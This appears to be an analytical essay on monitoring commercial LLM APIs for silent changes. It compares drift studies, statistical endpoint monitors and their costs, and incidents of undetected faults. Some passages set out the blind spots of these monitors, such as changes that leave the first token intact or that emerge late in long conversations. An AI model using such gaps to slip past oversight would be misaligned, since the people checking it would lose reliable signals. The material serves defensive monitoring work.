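In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected that the study had found changes in behaviour, not a loss of ability. They noted that the June version had put extra text around its code, so the code didn't run as delivered. Chen and colleagues' revised paper confirms this. With the extra text removed, GPT-4's pass rate rose by 18 points instead of falling by 42. There were only 50 problems, so by Wang's rule of thumb the rise has a standard error of about 7 points. The formatting change was still a problem for anyone whose software ran the code automatically.

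The first version of the study tested only prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their own test, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84 percent in March to 51 percent in June.

The choice of composite numbers could explain the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with small factors, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random between 1,000 and 20,000. About two-thirds of the composite numbers in that range are divisible by 2 or 5. A model that answered "composite" only when the last digit showed this would score about 84 percent on the revised test, the same as the March version. The 33-point fall may therefore reflect a different default guess more than worse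 arithmetic. Zou himself said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

Measuring on more dates makes a series easier to interpret. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT's scores month by month and found notable changes from March to April and from June to July, with little change in between, which suggests updates rather than gradual drift. But ChatGPT's score for recognising emotions rose from 24.9 in June to 28.9 in July, then fell to 25.1 in September. Without repeated runs within a month, nobody can tell whether two updates caused the rise and fall or the July score was just unusual.

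### Monitors that watch an interface

Running a full behaviour suite every hour would be expensive. Several groups have built cheaper monitors that only test whether a model's outputs still have the same distribution. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe one called Stability Monitor. It works in five steps:

1. The software sends a fixed set of prompts several times each, 800 short requests in all. The replies form a *fingerprint*.
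2. It converts every reply into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that allows it to measure how far apart two replies are.
3. For each prompt, it takes twice the average distance between old and new replies, then subtracts the average distance among the old ones and among the new ones. The sum of these results over all prompts is near zero if nothing has changed.
4. It turns this sum into a p-value with a permutation test, shuffling old and new replies together many times.
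5. It combines the p-values from successive fingerprints using e-values. After an alarm, the latest fingerprint becomes the new baseline.

Leshin and colleagues tested this on changes they made themselves, with a new fingerprint every hour. The monitor detected four of the changes at the next fingerprint: a different model family, a newer version, different serving software and compression to 8-bit numbers. A drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints to detect. They saw no false alarms before or after these changes, but the paper doesn't report a false alarm rate from long runs of an unchanged model. Successive p-values share a baseline, so they aren't independent, and multiplying e-values as if they were independent could raise too many alarms. The paper doesn't explain how the method deals with this.

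In November 2025, the monitor raised an alarm for nearly every fingerprint of the open model Kimi K2 from one provider, DeepInfra, and for none from the model's developer, Moonshot. DeepInfra's replies probably varied normally from hour to hour, for instance because requests went to different machines. The shuffling test counts any such variation as a change. Comparing a new distance with the distances between earlier fingerprints would show whether the new distance was unusual for that provider.

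*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses much less data. Some providers return the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to each likely next token. The method sends the single letter "x", requests one token, and uses a shuffling test to compare the average log probabilities from two periods. Because these values contain more information than the chosen token, the test could detect the change to a model after a single step of fine-tuning. But on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, only 23 percent of the reachable endpoints (ways to access a model) returned log probabilities.

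*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. Its method uses short prompts for which the model's two most likely tokens have almost the same probability. At temperature zero, the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other, and a tiny change in its weights can make it give the same one every time. The software finds these prompts by sending random inputs three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. It then records 50 replies to each of five prompts and later compares three new replies to each with that record. Three replies to one prompt can't reliably show whether the model has changed, because when two tokens are equally likely, all three replies will be the same 25 percent of the time. The method therefore averages over the five prompts.

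| Monitor | Access needed | New requests per check | Cost of hourly monitoring for a year | Smallest planted change found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability Monitor | Text replies | 800 | Not reported | Temperature 0.7 to 0.6, after 18 fingerprints |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | 10 | $0.14 | One step of fine-tuning |
| Nearly tied tokens | Text replies at temperature zero | 15 | $2.20 | One step of fine-tuning, less reliably |

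The two costs assume similar prices but different amounts of testing. The $0.14 a year pays for one request an hour, so a check with ten new replies takes ten hours. Ten requests every hour would cost about $1.40 a year, which makes the gap between the methods much smaller than it looks. For comparison, sampling 100 algebra questions every hour would cost $332 a year.

Both methods separated changed from unchanged models about equally well. Given one comparison with a changed model and one without, the changed one gets the higher score about 90 percent of the time. This figure averages over large and small changes, and an hourly monitor needs a much lower false alarm rate than it guarantees.

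When Chauvin and colleagues applied log-probability tracking to 189 real endpoints, they used a much stricter rule. They compared each day's 24 replies with the previous day's and reported a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average and also large in absolute terms. This rule accounts for each endpoint's normal variation, but it could miss a change spread over several weeks because it compares neighbouring days. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. They found none in 6.9 combined years of tracking OpenAI endpoints, but that is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 per endpoint per year. Two providers they had asked about earlier suspected changes declined to give details, and two others didn't reply.

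Daily tests with the method based on nearly tied tokens found eight lasting changes across 53 endpoints over 23 days. One matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter model in January 2026.

### Allowing for harmless rewording

With enough replies, a test will detect differences too small or too superficial to matter. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked Llama 3 8B whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great. It answered yes 87.0 percent of the time, and 94.8 percent when the name was written "R.A. Fisher". One description of the experiment also changes "great" to "a great man", so the dots may not explain the whole difference. With 168,700 replies to each wording, the difference is certainly not due to chance, but few users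 would consider the questions different.

Their test therefore checks whether a new yes rate differs from every rate that harmless rewordings produce. The tester chooses m acceptable wordings, collects r replies to each and to the new query, and calculates the gap between the new rate and the closest of the m rates. The new rate counts as different only if this gap exceeds a threshold, which depends on how much the rates vary between wordings.

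Suppose the model accepts correction in 80, 83, 85, 86, 87 and 89 percent of replies to six paraphrases in March. In April, the company repeats only the fourth paraphrase and gets 81 percent. Acharyya and colleagues' test would probably find no difference, because 81 is only one point from the closest March rate, even though the rate for that paraphrase has fallen five points. Comparing the same prompts in both months is more sensitive to drift, because the effect of wording cancels. Their test is more useful when the wording had to change, or when the company wants to know whether a change is larger than the one its users cause by rephrasing.

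The test works only for yes-or-no replies, and its guarantee needs a lot of data. The formula for the false alarm rate includes an error term of 2m/√r, where m is the number of wordings and r is the number of replies per wording. With six wordings, keeping that term to 5 percent takes 57,600 replies per wording. Using more wordings also raises the chance that one happens to match the new rate and hides a real change.

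### When changed outputs mean changed behaviour

An alarm from an interface monitor shows that the outputs have changed in some way, but not that the model has become less honest or less willing to accept correction. In one case from the log-probability study, the tokens' text changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the provider's software labels tokens. In December 2025, Stability Monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed.

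Wu and colleagues compared output changes with task performance at seven hosts of DeepSeek models. A host's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond had little detectable relation to how far its replies deviated from the reference. On Terminal-Bench, the pass rates of hosts with pronounced extreme deviations fell as tasks depended on more of the host's output, possibly because long tasks are more sensitive to such deviations. Seven hosts are very few for either conclusion, since a correlation would have to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant.

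A cheap monitor can still make a behaviour suite more useful by showing when the behaviour changed. Suppose the company has run the opening suite weekly for ten weeks when the monitor raises an alarm, and then runs it for five more. Comparing the average of the first ten readings with the average of the last five gives a minimum detectable change in the suite score of 2.8 points, down from 7.3 for two single readings. The company has to take the date from the monitor, because if it chose the date that made the scores differ most, it would too often find a change when there was none.

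The suite also has to run on a regular schedule, because a monitor can miss changes that matter. The two cheapest methods check only the first token of replies to very short prompts. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could shorten long replies without affecting that token. The methods might also miss new behaviour that appears only late in a long conversation. In a study that Kaplan cites, researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

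### Faults that evaluations missed

In September 2025, Anthropic published an account of three infrastructure faults that had made some of Claude's replies worse. One sent requests to misconfigured servers. Chauvin and colleagues recount that the faults went undetected for weeks, although at the peak they affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic said that its evaluations hadn't captured the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

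An average over all requests is a poor way to find such a fault. If 16 percent of replies come from faulty servers and the acceptance rate of those replies drops from 85 to 60 percent, the overall score falls by only 4 points. That rate would have to drop by about 46 points for the overall score to fall by 7.3 points, the opening suite's minimum detectable change.

The company might not see the 4-point fall. If a router sends all the requests in a session to the same server, a weekly test has an 84 percent chance of missing the faulty servers. Five sessions on separately chosen servers would include at least one faulty server 58 percent of the time. The company should then check the worst session as well as the average, using limits that account for picking the worst of five.

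Some changes affect only one product. Chauvin and colleagues list three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of xAI's Grok with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. If only the product uses the altered prompt, a monitor that sends its own prompts through the developer interface would miss the change, so the company also has to test through the product its customers use.
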